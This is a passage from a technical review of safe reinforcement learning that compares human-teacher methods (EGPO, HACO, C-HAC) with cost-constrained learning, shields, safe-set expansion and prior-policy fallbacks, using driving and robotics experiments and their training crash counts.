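The proofs for EGPO and HACO rule out this problem by assuming that the teacher's error rate ε is small in every state, including those the learner has created. Once the car is going too fast on the descent, every action leads to a crash, so ε is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The designer could instead count excessive speed itself as unsafe, but the teacher would then have to recognise when the speed becomes excessive, and a teacher who can't do this has a high κ.

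Reaction time makes this worse. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human can't quickly identify danger and respond. The overseer needed 0.8 seconds to judge one frame of Pong, and a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time.

A partial answer is to compare the learner's actions with the teacher's own, so that the teacher doesn't have to predict disasters. EGPO's guardian steps in when it would be unlikely to choose the learner's action itself. An instructor could apply a similar test on the descent by taking over as soon as the car went faster than the instructor would drive. This test catches unfamiliar dangers as well as familiar ones, provided the teacher stays away from them. But the test checks only one step at a time. With a finite set of actions and η = 5%, the guardian would let a learner make ten choices in a row that the teacher makes only 5% of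 the time each, even though the teacher would make all ten about once in ten trillion attempts.

Raising η or taking over earlier narrows this gap but leaves the learner less room to explore. Peng and colleagues found that performance fell as η rose above 0.05. Early takeovers can also teach excessive caution. In HACO, the human usually rescued the car by slowing it down, and the trained learner drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

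Saunders and colleagues suggest having the learner foresee some of the dangers itself. A learner that builds a model of the world from safe experience might predict a catastrophe without having caused one, just as chemists know to avoid certain substances that nobody has been exposed to. On the descent, such a learner could work out its braking distance from gentle stops on level ground and slow down before the instructor noticed anything wrong.

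## Learning under stated constraints without a teacher

A learner doesn't need a teacher to tell it when to slow down if it knows what it must not hit and can work out its own braking distance. Many researchers therefore replace the teacher with limits that the designer writes down in advance, and the learner looks for the best policy that respects them.

Written limits avoid some weaknesses of human teachers. A human overseer needs time for each judgement and gets tired, whereas a program can compare a car's speed with a 30 km/h limit sixty times a second, all night, without becoming less reliable. Anyone can also read the limit, dispute it and test the car against it, which is hard to do with an instructor's judgement.

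A limit also leaves the learner free in every other respect. Unlike the HACO learner, one given only a speed limit and a ban on collisions can't pick up a supervisor's slow driving, and it may find a route or technique that no human driver would have tried. Its regret is the gap between its performance and that of the best policy within the limits, so the standard doesn't depend on a teacher's skill. If nobody can write the limit down, the learner can infer it from demonstrations, as in Kim and colleagues' work, but then it needs a teacher again.

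### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions C₁, …, C_m to an ordinary MDP, each with a limit d₁, …, d_m. In the definition that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, the cost of a policy π is its expected discounted total,

J_Cᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

and the learner's task is to find the policy with the highest value J(π) among those for which J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i. If there are finitely many states and the designer knows all the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, linear programming gives the answer. The learner usually has to discover them by acting.

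The limit applies to average cost, so if a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0 and there is no discounting, a limit of 0.001 permits an average of one crash per thousand drives. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe stricter versions that require the total cost of a run to stay under a bound with at least a set probability, or limit the cost at every step. They also warn that setting the limit to zero can ruin the learner's performance.

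### Putting a price on cost

The classic way to solve a constrained MDP turns the limit into a price. The learner maximises J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d), where ν is the price of one unit of cost, known as the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program measures the policy's cost and changes the price to

max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d)),

where α sets how fast the price moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation". It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

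Suppose a delivery car may pass other vehicles closely at most 4 times per trip on average, and each close pass saves time worth 2 points. The untrained policy makes 6. In each round, training changes the number of close passes by 2 minus the current price, so it goes up while close passing pays and down when it doesn't. With α = 0.5 and a starting price of 0, the first ten rounds go like this:

| Round | Close passes per trip | Price after the round |
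|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

The car breaks the limit for four rounds and then becomes far more cautious than it needs to be. While it stays within the limit, the penalty falls back to zero, and by round 9 the car breaks the limit again. The penalty peaks two rounds after the close passes do, a lag of roughly a quarter of a cycle. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows the same quarter-cycle lag in the traditional Lagrangian method.

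The car averages 3.97 close passes per trip over the first eight rounds, which is within the limit. Some theoretical results count violations this way, so rounds below the limit offset those above it. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object that avoiding a collision today doesn't repair yesterday's crash, so they count only the amount by which each round exceeds the limit.

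Stooke and colleagues reduce the oscillation by making the penalty weight also depend on the current excess and on how fast the cost is changing. In the example, adding just the current excess to the penalty weight would bring the close passes down from 6 to 5, 4.5 and 4.25 without oscillation, but all four policies would still break the limit.

Oscillation remains a problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on constraint violations, with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, though its results so far are only from simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the oscillation gets worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. It adds a penalty that grows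 with the square of the violation, so the penalty takes effect before the multiplier adjusts.

Achiam and colleagues tried starting with a high penalty of 1,000 in their simplest simulated tasks. The learner stayed within the limit but earned much less reward. They also doubt that a high starting penalty is enough in general, because it falls while the learner behaves well and may then be too low when the learner tries something new. A simulated four-legged "ant" kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th round, when it learned to run and far exceeded the limit. A fixed penalty was no better. With a penalty of 1, the ant far exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

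### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization, or CPO, to keep every policy near the limit during training, and not only the last one. The program runs the current policy π_k and estimates how much cost each action adds compared with the policy's usual behaviour. This difference is the action's cost advantage, A_C. The program can then predict the cost of a new policy as

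J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ),

taking the states from the current policy and the actions from the new one. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ.

The prediction can be wrong because the new policy will visit different states. The KL limit keeps the two policies close, which bounds the error:

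J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, ignoring its sign.

This guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, it allows the new policy to exceed the limit by up to 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training very slow. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that fully guaranteed updates would be too small to be practical.

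In the experiments, CPO did much better than its bound. It brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. The cost also included the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state, to provide a safety margin.

Even so, both methods usually break the limit early in training. The Lagrange multiplier typically starts at zero and rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit. CPO computes a new multiplier at every update, but it uses data from a policy that may already be over the limit. If no nearby policy would meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward, and violations continue until such steps bring the policy back within the limit. Setting the multiplier better can't fix this, because a learner that starts with no information has to run a policy to measure its cost. *Replicable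 Constrained Bandits* (2026) calls the first rounds the most critical because the learner has no basis yet for choosing a safe strategy.

### Shields

A shield avoids this problem by using outside information. It is a program that checks each action before the learner takes it and blocks any that could break a written rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017), the designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car never enters the lake". An algorithm then builds the shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment.

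One way to build a shield is to work backwards from the forbidden states. An algorithm marks these states, then marks any state where every available action might lead to a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are none left to mark. The shield then allows only actions that can't lead to a marked state.

Suppose a car on a road divided into cells can change its speed by one at each step, and then moves forward by the number of cells equal to its new speed. Stopping from a speed of 3 takes it 2 + 1 = 3 cells further, and stopping from a speed of 2 takes it 1. The car is travelling at 2 with five free cells between it and a lake. If it speeds up to 3, it will have two free cells left and need three to stop, so the shield blocks the acceleration. If it stays at 2, it will have three left and need only one, so the shield allows that. The faster car would still have been on the road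 after the step, but no later actions could have kept it out of the lake. The instructor on the mountain descent recognised this kind of danger too late.

The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, so a designer can use the same one with any learning program. Alshiekh and colleagues report that shielding also improved learning in most of their tests. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded learner reached a reasonable reward in a small grid world but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

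The shield can fail if its model is wrong. If the model doesn't account for an icy road where the brakes work only half the time, the shield will let the car drive into the lake. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and argue that this is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state.

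Later work tries to learn the missing information. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates ranges for the transition probabilities from samples and builds a shield that is safe for the worst values in those ranges. The shield is very restrictive when there are few samples and loosens as data accumulates. But sampling an action means taking it, so the designer still needs a simulator, old records or a safe way to try actions. *ProSh* (2025) works without a model, using a learned estimate of future cost. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, which is likely to be poor early in training. The theory also focuses on deterministic environments.

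A shield that blocks an action must also choose a replacement. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, criticise existing shields for picking a safe action at random or handing over to a fixed controller, without considering how the choice affects the learner afterwards. Their shield simulates several safe continuations and favours the most promising one. They tested it only in grid worlds.

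### Zero violations, given a safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner can, with high probability, stay within its cost limit from the first episode without knowing the transition probabilities or the costs, if it starts with a strictly safe policy. The expected cost of such a policy is strictly below the limit.

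Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the known policy has a cost of 4. The learner repeats the known policy until a deliberately high estimate of its cost falls below 7, halfway between the two. It then considers every policy whose cost, estimated in the same way, is at most 10, and picks the one that could earn the most reward. The estimates include a large allowance for uncertainty about unfamiliar actions, so the learner can use these actions only a little at first, but each use shrinks the allowance. Over K episodes, regret grows roughly as √K. Earlier algorithms achieved the same rate, but their constraint violations also grew as √K.

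Stradi and colleagues extended this to rewards that change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Before each episode, their program tosses a weighted coin to choose between the known policy and a new one. If the known policy costs β, and the new one might cost as much as w, which is more than the limit d, it picks the known policy with probability

λ = (w − d)/(w − β).

With d = 10, β = 4 and w = 16, λ is ½, and the expected cost is at most ½ × 4 + ½ × 16 = 10.

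In these theorems, "zero violation" means only that the cost stays within the limit when averaged over the coin toss. On half the episodes in the example, the car follows a policy that might cost 16. That is reasonable if the cost measures a nuisance like hard braking. If it counts fatal crashes, a program can achieve "zero violation" and still crash as often as the limit allows.

Stradi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without further assumptions, no learner can both respect the limit in every episode and keep its regret sublinear. The difficulty is close to the "heaven or hell" problem because, as far as the learner knows before the first episode, any policy might exceed the limit.

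If a strictly safe policy exists but the learner doesn't know it, both groups can keep the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. That constant can be very large. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, the main term in Liu and colleagues' bound is about 400 million, before constants and logarithms, although no episode can cost more than 10. Their measure also allows episodes with costs below the limit to offset episodes with costs above it.

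Learning is slow when the known safe policy satisfies the constraints by only a small margin. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce this slowdown by first using the known policy to search safely for one with a larger margin. Suppose the known policy's margin is 0.01 and the largest possible is 1. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, regret after a million episodes is about 100,000 if the learner keeps relying on the original policy and about 1,100 if it searches first. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the rate achieved with the search by more than logarithmic factors.

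Plaut and colleagues point out that these results assume the learner knows a strictly safe policy from the outset, is reset periodically, and observes its safety costs. Their own learner works without any of these, but it needs a mentor. The requirement to observe costs is particularly hard to meet for catastrophes, because a car can count its hard stops but can't observe the small chances it takes of a fatal crash.

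### Expanding what is known to be safe

Another family of methods starts from a small set of states or actions known to be safe and enlarges it step by step. Suppose a car takes a bend at 50 km/h and measures a sideways force of 3, and the limit is 10. If the designer knows that the force never changes by more than 0.5 per km/h, any speed up to 64 km/h must be safe. The car tries 60, measures 5, and can now go up to 70.

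This works only if the outcomes of actions inside the safe set give information about actions outside it. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that otherwise a learner may know everything about its safe set and still be unable to show that any other action is safe. It then has to keep choosing from that set, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, apply the idea to machines such as drones and racing cars, without any resets. The learner knows the exact limits on its position, speed and controls, but not precisely how the machine responds. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error range, to keep a set of all the plausible responses. It then works in rounds:

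1. It computes the highest reward it could earn if the most favourable plausible model were true.
2. It computes the highest reward it can guarantee with a plan that stays within the limits and ends in the known safe set under every plausible model.
3. If the two are close enough, it stops exploring and uses the guaranteed plan.
4. Otherwise, it follows a plan that is safe under every plausible model but passes, under at least one of them, through a state where its predictions are uncertain.
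5. It updates the model as soon as it has learned something, and replans from where it is.

The fourth step always yields information, because the learner either reaches the uncertain state and takes a measurement there or ends up somewhere else, which shows that the model was wrong along the way. The learner always has a safe way back but rarely has to use it.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the machine never breaks a limit, and that exploration ends after a finite time with a nearly optimal plan. The plan is nearly optimal only over a fixed number of steps and among policies the learner can reach by gradual, safe changes. For example, the learner cannot find a faster line through a corner if every series of gradual changes leading to it includes unsafe driving.

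In simulations, a drone traced a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances and a car followed a race track. The method's cumulative regret was about a tenth or less of the regret of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored first and then pursued the reward. For the car, computing a sequence of controls took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real driving.

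The assumptions are demanding. The learner needs an initial safe set with a controller that keeps the machine inside it under every plausible model, and must already know fairly precisely how the machine behaves there. The designer must also supply bounds on the noise and on how complicated the unknown response can be.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy rather than a safe region. Its algorithm, SOOPER, gets this "prior" policy from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the run to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes that action and the prior policy chooses every action after it. The learner acts if the sum is below the limit, and otherwise the prior policy acts.

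Suppose the limit is 10 and the car has used up 4. If overtaking and then driving cautiously would add at most 5, the total would be at most 9, so the car may overtake. Once the car has used up 6, the same manoeuvre could bring the total to 11, so the prior policy chooses the action.

The learner trains inside a model of the world built from its own driving, where crashes do no harm. There, a run ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from that point. It therefore gains nothing by provoking a takeover, unlike an EGPO learner with no limit on takeovers. A bonus for visiting uncertain states keeps it exploring.

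With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the prior policy is safe under every model the learner initially considers plausible, that the model's error ranges are correct, and that the learner gets a reset after each episode. In practice, Wendl and colleagues estimate the error from the disagreement among several neural networks. They found this estimate reliable, but it doesn't guarantee the correct error ranges that the proof requires.

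SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the prior policy had trained on. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, where it chose an action sixty times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, it stayed within the cost limit during learning and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. This task is very different from driving on a city street, but the training took place on real hardware with nobody correcting the driving.

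The guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | What the learner needs at the start | Resets | What stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | An exact rule and a model of which actions could break it | Not required by the shield | Every step, if the model is right |
| Liu and colleagues; Stradi and colleagues | A strictly safe policy and its cost | After every episode | Expected cost in every episode |
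| Prajapat and colleagues | Exact limits, a safe set and a controller that stays inside it | None | Every step |
| Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model | After every episode | Expected cost in every episode |

### Is a known safe policy a teacher?

These methods arguably do have a teacher, because somebody had to supply the safe policy and know that it was safe, and the learner could not have found this out safely for itself. SOOPER's prior policy serves much the same purpose as EGPO's guardian. The policy may even come from a human teacher, since Wendl and colleagues mention safe learning from demonstrations, including Lindner and colleagues' work, as one source of such policies.

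Stradi and colleagues write that in many applications the safe policy is a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. For a delivery robot, this could mean staying in its depot. Such a policy can't show the robot how to make deliveries or answer its questions, but it takes up nobody's time. A designer can also check it once, before training begins, whereas a human supervisor has to be right every time.

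Whether a safe policy can simply do nothing depends on when it has to take over. Liu and colleagues and Stradi and colleagues choose a policy before each episode and keep it for the whole episode, so the safe policy only has to be safe from the starting point, and staying in the depot qualifies. SOOPER can switch to its prior policy in the middle of a drive. If that policy could only stop the car, the estimated cost of stopping in the fast lane would be so high that the learner could never enter it. To let the learner use the fast lane, the prior policy has to be able to drive. Doing nothing is not an option for a drone in mid-air. It seems fair to call SOOPER's prior policy a teacher, though a modest one that the learner soon outperforms, but a stretch to call a policy of staying in the depot a teacher.

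Both kinds of safe policy are safe only according to the costs that the designer wrote down, so neither can object to something that no rule mentions, as a human teacher can.

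## Which approach causes fewer unsafe acts during training

A human teacher can object to a danger that no rule mentions, which may prevent some accidents. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give the same task to learners with a teacher and learners with a cost limit. Most of them use MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. Wherever researchers counted training crashes, the learners with a teacher had far fewer in total. Much of the difference comes from their shorter training, though, and some of them crashed as often per step as learners without a teacher.

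### The driving experiments

The learners with a cost limit used CPO or the Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns only from its latest driving, while SAC also reuses older data and usually needs fewer steps.

Peng and colleagues first tested EGPO with a driving program as the teacher, on 100 training roads and 50 test roads. Each learner trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. They plotted the training crashes without giving totals, and EGPO's curve stays close to zero. Without the teacher, EGPO completed 85% of drives on the test roads, compared with 65% for SAC-Lagrangian, 43% for PPO-Lagrangian and 21% for CPO. In a smaller experiment on a single road, a person was the teacher, and the researchers reported the total number of training crashes.

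Li and colleagues tested HACO on 50 training roads and 50 test roads. A person watched for all 50 minutes of training and drove for 28% of the steps. The researchers also tested two other methods with a human supervisor, HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression (IWR), which imitates the supervisor's actions but gives extra weight to corrections.

Two later studies used the same simulator. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) introduced PVP, which resembles HACO but gives the person's action a fixed value of +1 and the rejected action −1. The paper also reran HACO with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced C-HAC, in which a person supervises the first 50,000 steps, for about an hour. The learner then practises alone for another 950,000 steps, using the policy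 it learned from the person unless it is at least 85% confident that its newer policy is better.

| Experiment | Learner | Training crashes | Training steps | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Test drives completed | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, one road | EGPO with a person | 6 | 15,000 | 0.4 | 90% | 0.12 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 453 | 185,000 | 2.4 | 94% | 0.06 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 285 | 200,000 | 1.4 | 60% | 0.43 |
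| HACO | HACO | 30 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.79 |
| | HG-DAgger | 38 | 50,000 | 0.8 | 4% | 2.38 |
| | IWR | 77 | 50,000 | 1.5 | 64% | 3.39 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 73% | 0.72 |
| | CPO | 4,360 | 1,000,000 | 4.4 | 21% | 1.71 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 11,640 | 1,000,000 | 11.6 | 51% | 1.18 |
| PVP | PVP | 77 | 40,000 | 1.9 | 86% | 0.90 |
| | HACO, repeated | 130 | 40,000 | 3.3 | 14% | 1.65 |
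| C-HAC | C-HAC | 176 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 91% | 0.16 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 8,730 | 1,000,000 | 8.7 | 62% | 0.64 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 26,550 | 1,000,000 | 26.6 | 26% | 0.88 |

The PVP study also lists learners with a cost limit, but their figures are identical to those in the HACO study. CPO's test results are also identical in the EGPO and HACO studies, although the two report different numbers of training steps and roads. These three studies, which share several authors, are therefore not independent evidence about the baselines. C-HAC comes from a different group, at Tianjin University.

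### Shorter training or safer driving?

SAC-Lagrangian had 61 times as many crashes in total as HACO. It trained for 33 times as many steps and crashed 1.8 times as often per step, so most of the gap comes from the length of training. In the single-road experiment, SAC-Lagrangian had 74 times as many crashes in total as EGPO, with 12 times as many steps and six times as many crashes per step.

A learner that can drive after 50 minutes of training has fewer chances to crash, but the total number of crashes also depends on when the researchers stop counting. SAC-Lagrangian needed only 185,000 steps to complete 94% of drives on the single road. If it had mostly stopped improving long before its millionth step in the HACO experiment, many of its 1,840 crashes there did little to improve its driving.

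The rate per step has the opposite bias. SAC-Lagrangian's average includes driving after hundreds of thousands of steps of practice, whereas HACO's covers only the first 30,000 steps. SAC-Lagrangian also collected 10,000 steps before it started learning, a third of the length of HACO's entire training.

C-HAC avoids both problems because it trained for as many steps as its baselines. It crashed 176 times, compared with 8,730 for SAC-Lagrangian. The baseline did unusually badly in this study, but C-HAC's total is still less than a tenth of the 1,840 crashes SAC-Lagrangian had in the HACO experiment. About 140 of C-HAC's crashes happened after the person had left, at a rate of one per 6,800 steps, compared with one per 1,400 while the person was watching. An hour of teaching therefore seems to have had a lasting effect.

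The repeat of HACO is much less favourable to teachers. When the teacher used a keyboard, HACO crashed 3.3 times per 1,000 steps, nearly twice SAC-Lagrangian's rate, and it completed only 14% of test drives. This was a single run, and it doesn't show whether the keyboard, the person or chance caused the poor result. In the same study, a person who did all the driving for 30,000 steps crashed 39 times, or 1.3 times per 1,000 steps. A learner supervised by someone who crashes that often is unlikely to crash much less often per step than SAC-Lagrangian.

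### What each learner had to work with

The comparison is also uneven because the learners had different sources of information:

| | Learners with a cost limit | EGPO | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for progress | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signal for each crash | Yes | No, but the program that taught it had one | No |
| Teacher | None | A program that completed 86% of test drives, or a person | A person who completed 98% of drives |
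| Teacher's own training | None | Long training in batches of 160,000 steps for the program | The person's earlier driving experience |
| Human attention | None | None with the program, all 15,000 steps with the person | All 30,000 steps |

The learners with a cost limit had one advantage over HACO, which received neither a reward nor a crash signal. But HACO's supervisor could act before a crash, whereas the crash signal helps only after one has happened.

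The cost limit was also high. Li and colleagues set it at one crash per drive for CPO and both Lagrangian methods. In the C-HAC study, a person's drives averaged 500 steps. At that length, a million steps is 2,000 drives, so the limit allowed about 2,000 crashes. SAC-Lagrangian's 1,840 crashes were close to that number, whereas HACO's supervisor was trying to prevent every crash. A limit of 0.01 crashes per drive might have produced a much safer learner or one that barely moved, and the experiment doesn't show which.

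Stricter methods than these were also available. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter such as a shield, and the driving experiments include no shields. They also predate some better constraint-based learners. In *SteinGate*'s tests (2026), CPO's cost stayed close to or above its limit for long periods of training, while the new method's cost stayed close to the limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compared its method with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and several others on four simulated robot tasks. Its method had the lowest average violation rate on three of them, and on two its rate fell rapidly early in training. Neither paper tested a learner with a teacher on these tasks, but stronger baselines would probably narrow the gap in driving.

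### Counting the teacher's own crashes

The program that taught EGPO also had to learn to drive. Peng and colleagues trained it with PPO-Lagrangian, doubling the cost of a crash and adding penalties for dangerous actions. They don't report how often it crashed. At PPO-Lagrangian's crash rate in the HACO experiment, a single batch of 160,000 steps would include about 1,900 crashes, more than SAC-Lagrangian had in a million steps. At the much lower rate from the single-road experiment, a batch would include about 230, but the program probably needed many batches. If the teaching program's crashes count, training a single learner with EGPO probably causes more crashes than training it with SAC-Lagrangian.

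The result changes if many learners share the teacher. If a teacher crashes 20,000 times during its own training and then saves each learner 1,800 crashes, using it reduces the total number of crashes once it has taught twelve learners. The teacher's own crashes matter little for HACO, because the supervisor had learned to drive for other reasons.

If the teacher trains in a simulator and the learner on a real road, only the learner's crashes can hurt anyone, so it is reasonable to ignore the teacher's. But a fair comparison would then also let a learner with a cost limit practise in the simulator first.

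### Adding a teacher to a cost limit

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, tested several ways of reusing earlier training. Their learner must change lanes on a simulated motorway. Its teacher is a program trained in a simpler setting, where it was rewarded only for moving. The learner has its own reward, plus a separate cost for following or being followed too closely, which a Lagrange multiplier controls. The experiment therefore tests a teacher combined with a cost limit and does not compare the two.

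In SRATRL, the teacher takes over for the rest of the drive once the cost passes a threshold. The threshold rises as the learner needs less help. The multiplier also sets how strongly the learner prefers actions the teacher would choose, so the teacher's influence grows when the learner drives too close to other cars.

After 500,000 steps, SRATRL crashed on 1% to 2% of test drives, depending on the traffic. PPO-Lagrangian crashed on 5% to 6% and SAC-Lagrangian on 6% to 9%. The study gives training results only as curves, which also show SRATRL with a low crash rate and the lowest cost most of the time.

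Two other results suggest that how a learner uses its teacher matters a great deal. One baseline started from the teacher's policy and continued training. It crashed on 2% to 5% of test drives, almost as few as EGPO's 1% to 4%, so much of EGPO's advantage over learners that started from nothing may come from the earlier training rather than the takeovers. However, this baseline had a relatively high safety cost during training, when a guardian should help most. When SRATRL's adaptive parts were removed, leaving only takeovers at a fixed threshold, the learner crashed on 34% to 39% of test drives, more than five times as often as PPO-Lagrangian with no teacher.

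*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) isolates the effect of advice better by comparing PPO-Lagrangian with and without signals from a model that interprets images and text. On difficult MetaDrive roads, the signals lowered the rate of catastrophes by 12.2 percentage points across ten runs. They made no detectable difference on medium roads, and on easy roads the rate rose in all three runs, by 18.7 points on average. The roads differed in length and traffic, so the cause of this pattern is unclear. In separate robot simulations, the rates were 12.7% with the signals and 13.2% without them, a difference too small to be conclusive.

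### A controller that never had to learn

Some teachers are controllers that engineers calculate from a mathematical model of the machine, so producing them causes no training crashes. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a learner around such a controller, which can return the machine to safety from anywhere inside a known region.

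Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead of switching between them. The machine carries out (1 − λ) times the learner's action plus λ times the controller's. The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge. Blending also reduces exploration near the edge. When λ is 0.8, the random variation in the learner's actions is a fifth of its usual size.

The table gives the average number of safety violations on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling blood sugar with insulin, flying a quadcopter to a goal, and walking a four-legged robot over rough ground.

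| Method | Pole | Blood sugar | Quadcopter | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with no safety measure | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| AdaLam: blends in a safe controller, with a weight chosen only to raise reward | 40 | 0 | 47,150 | 961 |
| SimplexRL: a safe controller takes over near the edge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Lagrangian learner did no better than SAC with no safety measure on any task, and on the quadcopter it had over 100 times as many violations. AdaLam has a safe controller, but it still had 19 times as many violations as plain SAC on the quadcopter because nothing forced it to follow the controller near danger. The controllers that prevented nearly all violations could override the learner's actions.

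SimplexRL's abrupt takeovers made learning harder. SimplexRL earned an average return of 17.5 on the quadcopter, compared with 741 for AutoSafe. When the controller replaces an action completely, many different bad actions lead to the same result, so the learner gets little information about how to improve.

These results depend on an adequate model of the machine, which the Lagrangian learner didn't need. Cao and colleagues warn that a poor or overly cautious model can limit what the learner achieves. They also warn that moving obstacles may require the controller or its safe region to change during operation, which would make a busy street much harder to handle than a pole on a cart.

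### Safe training and a safe final policy

The final policies differ much less than the training totals do. HACO crashed 0.79 times per test drive and SAC-Lagrangian 0.72 times, although SAC-Lagrangian had crashed 61 times as often in training. PVP crashed 0.90 times per test drive, also more than SAC-Lagrangian. On the single road, SAC-Lagrangian finished with half as many crashes per drive as EGPO. But C-HAC and the EGPO learner taught by a program finished safer than the learners with a cost limit in the same studies, and C-HAC had a quarter as many crashes per drive as SAC-Lagrangian.

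Cloning causes no crashes in training, but in the HACO experiment the cloned policy averaged one crash per test drive. In the EGPO experiment, the cloned policy had 250,000 steps of the program's driving to copy and crashed less than any other method, at 0.13 crashes per drive. This was partly because it drove at 15 km/h, while EGPO averaged 27.5 km/h. The cloned policy also completed only 57% of its drives.

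If training takes place entirely in a simulator, a developer should choose the approach that produces the better final driver. The number of unsafe acts during training matters when the learner has to practise among people or with expensive equipment.

### From simulators to real machines

MetaDrive lets researchers run dangerous learners and count their crashes, which nobody could do on a public road. But its crashes are not much like real ones, because hitting a cone counts the same as hitting a car and a drive can continue afterwards. One learner in the EGPO experiment averaged 8.7 crashes per test drive, whereas a real car would usually have stopped after the first. The totals are therefore more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting how many accidents to expect.

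A person supervising a simulated car also faces no danger, sees everything on a screen and may take over earlier or later than in a real car. Even small changes to the simulation can affect the results. When Huang and colleagues replaced their simulated traffic with recorded movements of real cars on a Californian motorway, SRATRL's crash rate rose from 1% or 2% to 9%. PPO-Lagrangian's rose to 15%, so SRATRL still crashed less often, but its advantage shrank. This test is also unrealistic, because the recorded cars couldn't brake or swerve to avoid the learner.

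A few learners have trained on real machines. A vehicle using C-HAC trained for 100,000 steps on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, bicycles and other cars, with a person ready to take over. The vehicle then completed its training route and a new one. By 80,000 steps, the car in Li and colleagues' *From Learning to Mastery* could complete its route without help. Cao and colleagues trained AutoSafe on a real cart and pole, and Wendl and colleagues trained their race car within its cost limit with nobody correcting it.

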